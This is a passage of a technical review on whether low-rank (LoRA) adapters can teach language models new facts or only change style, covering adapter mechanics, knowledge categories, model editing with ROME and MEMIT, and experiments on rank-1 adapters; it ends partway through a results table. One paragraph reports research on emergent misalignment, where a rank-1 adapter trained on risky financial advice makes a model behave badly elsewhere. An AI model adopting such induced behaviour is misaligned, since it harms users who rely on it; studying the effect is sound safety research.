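# Can low-rank adapters add new facts to a language model, or only change its style and behaviour?

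## What a low-rank adapter is and what counts as a new fact

A low-rank adapter is a small set of trained weights that developers add to a large language model while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, refers to both the method and the adapters it produces. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, as an alternative to retraining a whole model that needs fewer computing resources. It is now one of the most common ways to fit a model to a task, a house style or a specialist field.

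Researchers disagree about whether a low-rank adapter can teach a model facts as well as style. For example, a company may want a chatbot that answers in the company's tone and can also answer questions about its products. Fine-tuning a model to adopt a tone is routine, but the conventional advice discourages using fine-tuning to teach it facts. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) traces this advice partly to model providers' documentation, which recommends fine-tuning for things that are easier to show than to tell. Testing the advice requires being precise about what an adapter is, and even more precise about what makes a fact new to a model.

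### Training and the two kinds of layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. Pre-training does this over a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset. If each example consists of a context x and a target text y, fine-tuning maximises the sum, over all examples and all tokens of the target, of

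log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token in the target adds one term to the training loss, whether it belongs to a greeting or a date. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of training that use very different amounts of data. Instruction fine-tuning uses tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of question-and-answer pairs, while continued pre-training uses billions of tokens of plain text from one domain. Results from one may not carry over to the other.

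Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. At every position in the text, the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Attention layers move information between positions. In the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?", they let the last position, where the answer must begin, use information from the words "Toledo District". MLP layers transform the hidden state at each position separately. Both kinds of layer work mostly by multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. In Llama models, for example, an attention layer has four such matrices (query, key, value and output) and an MLP layer has three (gate, up and down).

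### The adapter

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trained correction to it. In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the adapted matrix is

W + (a/r)BA

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Here r is the rank, and a is a fixed constant. Training changes only A and B.

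A reduces the input x from d_in numbers to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. The model scales the result and adds it to Wx, the frozen matrix's output. At rank 1, the adapter measures how far x points in one direction and adds a proportionate amount of one vector. At rank 16, it has sixteen such pairs of direction and vector to combine. Rank therefore limits how many independent directions the correction can respond to within a single matrix, but not how large the correction can be.

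Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model. The factor a/r is a convenience. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that dividing by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on a, whatever the rank. They add that experiments favour setting a to 2r, which makes the factor 2, because if a is constant, training may settle on a low-rank solution even when r is large.

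A holds r × d_in weights and B holds d_out × r, so adapting one matrix takes r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. A 4096 × 4096 matrix, the size Biderman and colleagues use as their example, contains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The saving shrinks as the rank rises, and at rank 2048 the adapter would have as many parameters as the matrix. In expressive power, LoRA differs from full fine-tuning by degree. Hu and colleagues note that applying LoRA to every matrix, with the rank raised to that of the original weights, roughly recovers the expressive power of full fine-tuning.

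Hu and colleagues proposed that so small a correction can work because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few directions are enough to express it. On GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. But their tasks included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, and Biderman and colleagues remark that the tasks behind the hypothesis are relatively easy for modern models. Learning several thousand unrelated facts is a different sort of task, and the hypothesis alone gives no reason to expect that a rank of one or two would be enough for it.

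Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the MLP layers for later work, but developers now usually adapt both. The choice matters because, as Tan and colleagues explain, an adapter on an MLP layer changes the hidden state at a position directly, while an adapter on an attention layer acts through averages over earlier positions and the weights in those averages.

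After training, a developer can compute W + (a/r)BA once and store the result, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The developer can also keep the adapter as a separate file. For GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter on two of the attention matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

### Format and fact

Format means an answer's layout, length, tone and opening words, and the habit of answering at all. A fact is a question together with its correct answer. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewrote a chatbot's replies in ten tones. An original reply called pineapple on pizza a classic debate, and the formal version called it "a subject of ongoing culinary discourse", which changed the tone but not the content. In another experiment, they trained a model on articles about 2024 events that happened after its pre-training data ended. One article reported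 that the heat index in Iba, in the Philippines, reached 53 °C on 28 April 2024, a number the model could not learn from a change of format alone.

Style and facts also differ in how much information they contain. Zhao and colleagues put a writing style at about five bits, roughly the outcome of five coin tosses, whereas their articles contained hundreds of separate facts. But they do not accept that the two differ in kind, because a series of small steps connects them. An instruction to write in British English is close to an instruction to write as a British person would. That is close to playing an athlete who competes for England at a World Cup, which is close to acting as if England had won. The first instruction concerns style and the last involves a claim about the world, but it is hard to say where one becomes the other.

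This is a fair objection to treating style and knowledge as entirely separate, but it matters less for experiments, because researchers can build data that vary one and hold the other constant. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) do this by training on questions that the model already answers reliably, which teaches the format of a short answer without adding content. They then add content by including questions that the model cannot answer. Tan and colleagues use invented personnel records. Most of their examples include the record in the prompt and ask for one of its fields, so the model only has to copy. A few ask for a certain user's code without providing the record. The answer, "49", appears only as the training target, so a model can return it reliably only if its weights have stored it.

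Ordinary training data can mix style and facts in a single example. For example, a reply in an instruction dataset might read "Great question! The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda." The training objective sums the terms for all the reply's tokens, so the same update makes both the cheerful opening and "Punta Gorda" more probable. Whether the fact is *new* depends on the model. If the model already gives the right capital, the second sentence teaches it little more than phrasing.

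It is also hard to spot new facts by reading a dataset. Kaplan and colleagues found that facts in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, were mixed into the instructions and responses, and they needed a second language model to flag the samples that contained facts and extract the underlying statements. They then wrote a plain question for each statement and checked whether the model under study could already answer it.

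### Deciding that a fact is new

The standard check for whether a fact is new to a model is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues devised it for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which tested whether training on unfamiliar facts damages a model's knowledge of familiar ones. SliCK is based on the premise that a model's knowledge of an answer is a matter of degree, measured by how often the model produces that answer when asked the question repeatedly.

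They put each question to the model with ten different prompts. Every prompt opens with four solved examples of the same type, so a question about one person's occupation follows four others about occupations. The examples show the model the expected answer format, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from unfamiliarity with it. For each prompt they collect one "greedy" answer, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. They use the pattern of correct answers to place each question in one of four categories, shown here with examples from the paper.

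| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan; Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
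| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

Below, a new fact means one in the Unknown category, and facts in the other three categories count as known. Not every study uses all four categories. Kaplan and colleagues train only on the two extremes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, leaving out WeaklyKnown. They classified 14,373 of 21,036 questions as Unknown for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Their matching rule is looser than the original and accepts any response that contains the correct answer or an alias. But they used ten prompts per question, without the large batch of random samples, so some of their Unknown facts might have counted as WeaklyKnown under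 the original procedure.

The Unknown label is sometimes wrong because exact matching rejects some correct answers. If the expected answer was Hubbard County, for example, "Minnesota" would have been marked wrong, even though the county is in Minnesota. When Gekhman and colleagues read through 100 answers that had failed the match, 90 were really wrong, six were paraphrases and four were right at a coarser or finer level of detail. A second check supports the label more strongly. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so few of them can have been about facts it already knew.

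A question's label also depends on the model. Gekhman and colleagues found that about 8% of questions asking for a capital were Unknown to the Google model they used. Kaplan and colleagues found 36% with a much smaller model and a somewhat different selection from the same dataset.

There are other ways to get facts that a model cannot have seen. Zhao and colleagues rely on dates, and Tan and colleagues use random codes. Invented facts are certain to be new to the model, but Gekhman and colleagues decided against them. Facts about invented people represent only a small part of new knowledge, because the model has usually seen the subject before and lacks some detail. False facts about real people are also a problem, because training a model to say that Barack Obama was born in London would overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one. Avoiding invented facts seems right for questions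 about ordinary knowledge, but random codes are cleaner for measuring storage alone.

### Measuring what an adapter has learned

Codelength is a finer measure than marking answers right or wrong. It is the number of bits needed to encode a text using a model's predictions. If the model gives the text probability p, its codelength is −log₂ p. An answer with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits, because 1024 = 2¹⁰, and an answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. An adapter that raises the probability of the right answer from 1/1024 to 1/2 shortens its codelength by 9 bits. The codelength of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' codelengths, because their probabilities multiply. Maximising the log-probability of the training targets is the same as minimising their codelength.

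The correct answer to an Unknown fact has a low probability under the model, but not necessarily zero. If that probability is 1/1024, 160 plain random draws would include the answer only about 14% of the time, and SliCK's sampling, which favours likely answers, would find it even less often.

Codelength also allows a rough division between format and fact. Some of the secrets that Tan and colleagues planted were random two-digit codes, and guessing blindly among the hundred possible codes gives a codelength of 6.6 bits. Before fine-tuning, the codelength was about 9.1 bits, because the model also gave some probability to answers that were not two-digit codes. An adapter that learned only to answer with a two-digit code could bring this down to 6.6 bits. Only a reduction below 6.6 bits counts as memory, because it requires information about the code itself.

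Ordinary training examples have no such exact baseline. Tan and colleagues instead compare the bits saved on the training answers with the bits saved on unseen answers from the same task, and treat any extra savings on the training answers as information about those particular examples. In separate experiments on random text, they estimated the capacity of LoRA adapters on a small model at 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter.

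Low codelength on a trained answer is only weak evidence that a model has learned a fact. There are at least three tests for this, each stricter than the last, and the heat index in Iba can serve as an example for all of them.

1. The model answers the question it was trained on: "What was the heat index recorded in Iba on 28 April 2024?"
2. It answers a reworded question: "How hot did it feel in Iba on that date, allowing for humidity?"
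3. It uses the fact in an inference: "By how many degrees did the heat index in Iba on that date exceed 40 °C?"

Pletenev and colleagues apply the first test, deliberately keeping the training questions in their test set to see whether the adapter has absorbed them. Zhao and colleagues include problems of the third sort and report that models often fail to use a fine-tuned fact in multi-step reasoning even when they can state it when asked directly. Part of the disagreement over adapters probably arises because "learned" can mean any of the three.

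One view is that an adapter mainly changes how a model answers. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that LoRA taught models how to begin a response and which stylistic tokens to use, though they limit the claim to instruction tuning. Others hold that an adapter can store new facts. Pletenev and colleagues report a rank-1 adapter that learned 500 facts the base model had never got right. A third view is that whether an adapter adds facts depends on the training data and objective. Tan and colleagues report a supporting argument from John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per sampled answer, whereas a written-out target supplies information with every token.

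## The view that adapters mainly change how a model answers

Some researchers think that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that a low-rank adapter mostly changes how the model presents it. The first evidence for this view was that very small changes are enough to fine-tune a model well. Later studies looked at which words an adapter changes, and recent ones looked at how much can be achieved by changing a model in a single direction.

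### How small a change can be

The argument is slightly older than LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers fine-tuning really needs to adjust. They kept a model's starting weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, θ_d. A fixed random projection P spread those numbers across all of the model's weights:

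θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trained parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, for example, the target is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed to train only about 200 to reach the 90% threshold on a task that involved judging whether two sentences were paraphrases.

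The intrinsic dimension fell as pre-training went on and was generally lower for larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues concluded that pre-training gives a model a compact way of describing tasks, so fine-tuning only has to supply a short description. For the paraphrase task, that description took less than a kilobyte. However, 90% is an easy target when there are only two possible answers. Harder tasks also needed more numbers. For example, a difficult set of inference problems had a consistently higher intrinsic dimension than judging whether a Yelp review was positive.

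Hu and colleagues built LoRA on this idea, and their results on GPT-3 seemed to confirm it. With adapters on the query and value matrices, accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They also compared the directions learned by adapters of rank 8 and rank 64. Only the most important direction overlapped strongly, and they suspected that the others were mostly noise. But they did not expect a small rank to work for every task. Their footnote gives the example of a task in a different language from the pre-training data, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

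Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this view to knowledge in *LIMA*, where they proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and responses, chosen for varied questions and a uniform style of answer. Human judges rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. Adding only 30 conversations to the training data greatly improved its ability to hold a conversation.

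That is good evidence that a model can learn a format from few examples, but weaker evidence about facts. The judges chose the response they preferred, and a model could do well with them whether or not it had learned any facts from the thousand examples. Zhou and colleagues also used standard fine-tuning and do not mention adapters, so their hypothesis is about alignment data rather than low rank.

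In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then state the hypothesis precisely, as the claim that many complex tasks need only a short program if it can use a pre-trained model. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained models they tested scored at most 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest of them to 72.2%.

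This definition also helps to answer some critics. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its final output layer, and found that reasoning tasks needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to restrict the term to one layer, and that changing only this layer gives neither short programs nor high scores. They accept that the last few points of performance can require a large program. One pre-trained model with three billion parameters reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

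### Which words an adapter changes

Ghosh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view, because they compared fine-tuned models with their base models word by word. They fine-tuned five base models, including three sizes of Llama 2, on instruction datasets ranging from LIMA (1,000 examples) to Tülu-v2-mix (326,000). They used either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 8, and found that varying the rank from 2 to 32 made no substantial difference. Every run made three passes over the data with the same learning rate.

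Their measurement works as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model answers an instruction, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the instruction and the answer so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The researchers look up where the fine-tuned model's token falls in the base model's ranking. They call the token unshifted if it comes first, marginal if it comes second or third, and shifted if it comes lower.

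They also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

After LoRA training, the models mostly produced tokens that the base model would have chosen anyway, and training on more data hardly changed this. They diverged most from the base model in the first 5% of each sentence, and the divergence then dropped sharply. The shifted tokens were mainly words that open a response, such as "However", and stylistic words such as "typically". With full fine-tuning, the shift was larger and more evenly spread through each sentence, and it affected all kinds of words. About 81% of the words that began with a shifted token appeared in the training data.

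An adapter can affect a whole answer by changing its first few words. Once the reply has a direct, helpful opening, the base model's own predictions may be enough to complete it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore call LoRA a "response initiator" and write that "most of the answer comes from pre-trained knowledge".

They also found that relying on this knowledge gave better answers. GPT-4 graded responses to 800 general instructions, and LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and usefulness than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326 times as many. On a test of medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general instructions beat a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples. Human experts traced 87% of the false or unhelpful phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, but only 13.9% of those from LoRA models.

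These results are evidence of what LoRA does with ordinary instruction data, but they are a poor test of whether it stores facts. A name or a date takes up only a few tokens, so an adapter could learn many of them without much effect on an average over whole responses. The test instructions were also general, and an adapter that had memorised an obscure date would show this only if asked about that date.

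The shared learning rate is another problem. Biderman and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, and that a poorly chosen rate hurt LoRA's results more. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. Some of the difference that Ghosh and colleagues observed may therefore come from adapters that had not trained far enough, rather than from low rank itself. Sentence openings and stylistic words recur throughout the data, so they are probably among the first things an adapter learns.

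### Chat quality at low rank

Biderman and colleagues avoided this problem. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Tülu-v2-mix, but first searched for suitable learning rates and chose 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, which is half the LoRA rate above and ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the best rate also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes.

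They tested each model after two, four and six passes over the data. MT-bench measures chat quality by having GPT-4 grade two-turn conversations, MMLU consists of questions from 57 academic subjects, and GSM8K again tests school mathematics. The table gives the best of each model's three scores on each benchmark.

| Training method | MT-bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 6.00 | 50.4% | 28.0% |
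| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.94 | 50.9% | 29.5% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.89 | 50.2% | 33.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.86 | 50.7% | 32.4% |

All four methods more than doubled the base model's MT-bench chat score of 2.74. The differences between the methods were within the margin of error, and rank 16 was enough to match full fine-tuning. But higher ranks did better in mathematics, and also in the same researchers' larger experiments on code and mathematics. This roughly fits the idea that learning a conversational format requires changing a model in only a few directions, while some other kinds of learning require more.

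However, MT-bench has only 80 questions and the scores varied a good deal, so it could miss a modest difference in quality. The similar MMLU scores also do not show that the adapters failed to learn facts, because full fine-tuning did no better and MMLU does not specifically cover facts that were in the training data and new to the model.

### One direction of change

More recent work has used adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible. In 2025, Turner and colleagues used one to produce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust this effect is, but also trains a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice. The adapter's scaling constant a is 256, so the factor a/r is also 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters in the same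 study. This large factor lets the adapter have a strong effect along its single direction.

Rank-1 adapters can also improve a model's reasoning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain that full fine-tuning gave a 32-billion-parameter model on three reasoning benchmarks. However, "rank-1" describes each matrix separately, and this adapter had 448 components across the model's attention and MLP layers, so it could change the model in many directions.

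A LoRA adapter can change the hidden state differently for each input, but it may not learn to do so. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on single layers. They compared the vectors that the adapters added to the hidden state for the last 20 tokens of a training example with those added for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors lay along the same line, so the adapters had learned to push the model in one direction regardless of the text.

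Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, turned this observation into the strongest current version of the view. If ΔW is the adapter's correction to a matrix and z is the hidden state entering that matrix, the adapter adds ΔWz to the output. With μ as the average of z over many inputs, this splits into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

What an adapter adds to a matrix's output can be split into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Researchers trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. They then removed the varying part, so that each adapter added only a constant vector to each matrix's output. On average, the models kept 85% of their gains in accuracy.

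They next trained constant vectors directly, one per layer, and called the result a shift adapter. Across the same models and tasks, mean accuracy was 74.6% with a shift adapter and 74.5% with LoRA, up from 62.0% for the base models. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift adapter had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA adapter had 9.2 million. The vectors are the same for every question, so any differences between answers to different questions must come from the frozen base model. Gröger and colleagues therefore argue that the base model "already contains the capacity needed for task-specific expertise" and that adaptation only activates it.

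This is a strong argument about skills, but some of their other results complicate it. The constant part of a LoRA adapter is often sufficient but not necessary. When they removed it and kept only the varying part, the models still kept between 61% and 84% of their gains, depending on the method of removal. LoRA could also teach an early checkpoint of a language model, trained on only nine billion tokens, to answer in scripts that a shift adapter could not. Of the 42 non-Latin scripts they tested, LoRA adapters succeeded with at least 40 and shift adapters with no more than eight. After 105 billion tokens of pre-training, the two methods did about equally well. At the earlier stage, LoRA seems to have added an ability that the base model did not yet have.

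Their experiments with arbitrary rules come even closer to testing whether adapters can add facts. They trained adapters on a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, neither of which the base model could have known. Keeping only the constant part of a LoRA adapter preserved 74% of the gain, less than for any other kind of behaviour they tested. But shift adapters trained directly on these rules did as well as LoRA. This works because later layers combine the constant vector with a hidden state that depends on the input, so the same vector can lead to different outputs for different words. The base model could already use a table, but the table's contents came from training, so even this very small adapter had stored some new content.

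### From format to facts

The experiments show that a small adapter is enough to change the format of a model's answers, but they do not establish a limit on what else an adapter can store, so they do not rule out facts. Facts can also take up little space. At 6.6 bits each, 500 random two-digit codes contain about 3,300 bits, less than the 4,358-bit program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to improve a model's mathematics. A small adapter could eventually run out of room for facts, but its size alone does not restrict it to style.

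Adapters may also seem to learn format and little else because of the training data. In three passes over Alpaca, a model trains about 156,000 times on the dataset's general style of response, but only three times on a date that appears in a single response. Gekhman and colleagues also found that models learn new facts more slowly than known ones. A model trained on ordinary instruction data will therefore tend to learn format much more thoroughly than facts, whatever the rank of the adapter.

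Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that too little repetition should have held back both methods, yet full fine-tuning learned far more of the content than LoRA when Ghosh and colleagues gave both the same data and the same number of passes. This suggests that LoRA learns content more slowly under those conditions. But the comparison does not separate the effect of low rank from that of the learning rate, which probably let full fine-tuning change the model more. A fairer test would tune the learning rate for each method, repeat a set of new facts many times and then ask the model about those facts directly.

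Supporters of this view could also argue that recalling a memorised answer is not the kind of learning that matters. Gröger and colleagues similarly say that an adapter has activated a capacity if a constant vector improves performance on new inputs, and that it has memorised something if the improvement is limited to items from its training data. By this definition, an adapter that can only repeat the heat index in Iba has memorised a number. The distinction is useful, but it changes the claim. A company that wants its chatbot to give the right price for a product may need this memorisation, and evidence that adapters are good at activating existing skills does not show that they are bad at memorising facts.

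## The view that adapters can store new facts

Some researchers hold that a low-rank adapter can store facts that the base model never had. They first point to model editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model by altering its weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of a single MLP layer. This matrix has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, although ROME calculates it from a formula instead of training it.

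### Writing one fact with a rank-one matrix

ROME treats the last matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that pairs keys with values. A key is the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle". The value is the vector that comes out, which carries information about the subject, such as its city. The columns of a matrix K hold the existing keys, and the columns of V hold their values. Meng and colleagues assume that pre-training has already made WK as close as possible to V in squared error, which means that

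WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To write a new fact, they look for a matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v\* for a chosen key k\*, and that otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can. The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* adds one term to the equation, with an unknown vector Λ:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the old equation from the new one, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C then gives the update:

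Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* also determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value v\* and the value the matrix currently returns for k\*. The denominator is a scalar that scales the correction so that k\* gets exactly v\*. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines which inputs the correction responds to. C, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction, and its inverse makes the correction respond less to the directions they use most. Since Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row, their product has rank one, and they correspond to B and A in an adapter.

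ROME finds k\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings, so that k\* does not depend on one context. It finds v\* by adjusting the output vector, not the weights, until the model predicts the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes a neutral prompt such as "Space Needle is a".

Writing a fact can change the outputs for other keys, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so it maps every key to itself, and the new fact requires (1, 0) to map to (1, 2). The gap is (0, 2). If C is also the identity, the correction multiplies this gap by the first number in the input. It doesn't change the output for (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the key (1, 0), but it does change the output for (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with that key.

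Now suppose (0.6, 0.8) occurs 25 times among the existing keys and (0, 1) occurs four times. C then has rows (9, 12) and (12, 20), and the correction multiplies the gap by a key's first number minus 0.6 times its second.

| Key | Value before | Value after, if C is the identity | Value after, with the real C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the new fact | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.2) |
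| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.0) | (0.6, 1.04) |

Using C reduces the leak into the common key from 1.2 to 0.24, but it now disturbs the rarer key. With only two dimensions, it is impossible to protect both keys. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 dimensions, which leaves much more room to separate one subject from the rest. Such leaks are a form of interference, which may also explain why training on new facts damages known ones.

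The method worked well on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases after rounding, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

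Editing a model to state something false overwrites an old fact instead of adding a new one. But ROME's rank-one edits also raised accuracy from 22.2% to 99.8% on zsRE, a set of factual questions that the model mostly got wrong before editing. This is strong evidence that a rank-one matrix can hold a fact. It does not show that ordinary training would find such a matrix, or that one small adapter could hold thousands of facts.

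### From one fact to thousands

Repeating ROME's edits soon damages the model. In tests on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, performance was good up to ten edits but was already declining at 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates a single correction for a whole batch of facts:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

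The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired values and the values the matrix currently returns. C₀ represents the old keys, weighted by how strongly to protect them. MEMIT finds the best compromise among all the facts, without requiring an exact match for any of them. It also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J).

With 10,000 real facts from zsRE, MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached only 21.0%. MEMIT was less precise with 10,000 false statements, after which the true answer for related subjects was still the more probable one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5%. MEMIT's precision may also depend on writing the facts in a single batch. In a test reported in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*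 (2024), MEMIT wrote facts one by one, and the model's answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse.

However, MEMIT's correction Δ can have high rank. Each new key can raise its rank by one, so a large batch can make it full-rank. A rank-16 adapter may still hold more than 16 facts per matrix, because the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. The limit of 16 would apply only if each key had to return its own arbitrary vector.

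An idealised example shows that even a rank-1 adapter could store thousands of facts. A rank-1 adapter reduces each input to one number, s. Suppose the possible answers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model gives answer j a score of js − j²/2. The answer whose number is closest to s then scores highest. If s is 3, for example, answers 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4. The adapter can therefore select any answer by giving the subject the right value of s. With keys of 14,336 dimensions, a single row of weights can assign chosen values of s to as many as 14,336 subjects, if their keys are linearly independent.

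Answers in real models are not arranged so neatly, and nearby values of s would be easy to confuse, so the example shows only that rank does not cap the number of facts. Theoretical work supports this. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports that the number of associations a small network can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), the limit for a d × d matrix depends on p log p / d², where p is the number of associations. For large d, p can therefore be far greater than d, the matrix's maximum possible rank. The analysis also covers products of two thinner matrices, but only when their inner width is a fixed fraction of d, so it does not directly apply to rank 1.

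### A rank-1 adapter trained on up to 3,000 facts

Pletenev and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can put many new facts into a very small adapter. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a rank-1 adapter on the three MLP matrices in each of its 32 layers, about 1.8 million trained parameters in total, and did not adapt the attention layers. They trained it on between one and 3,000 Unknown facts, such as that Matthew Barlow is a member of the band Ashes of Ares. Every run made ten passes over its data. Some runs added one or ten HighlyKnown facts for each new fact, and others added one or ten paraphrases of the new fact's question.

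Recall is the proportion of trained facts that the model then answered correctly. To look for wider effects, the researchers reclassified all 21,036 questions after training. A positive shift means a question moved to a better-known category, for example from Unknown to MaybeKnown, and a negative shift means the opposite. They also tested the model on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA scores here are for choosing the one true answer from a list.

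| New facts in training | Recall | Positive shift | Negative shift | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
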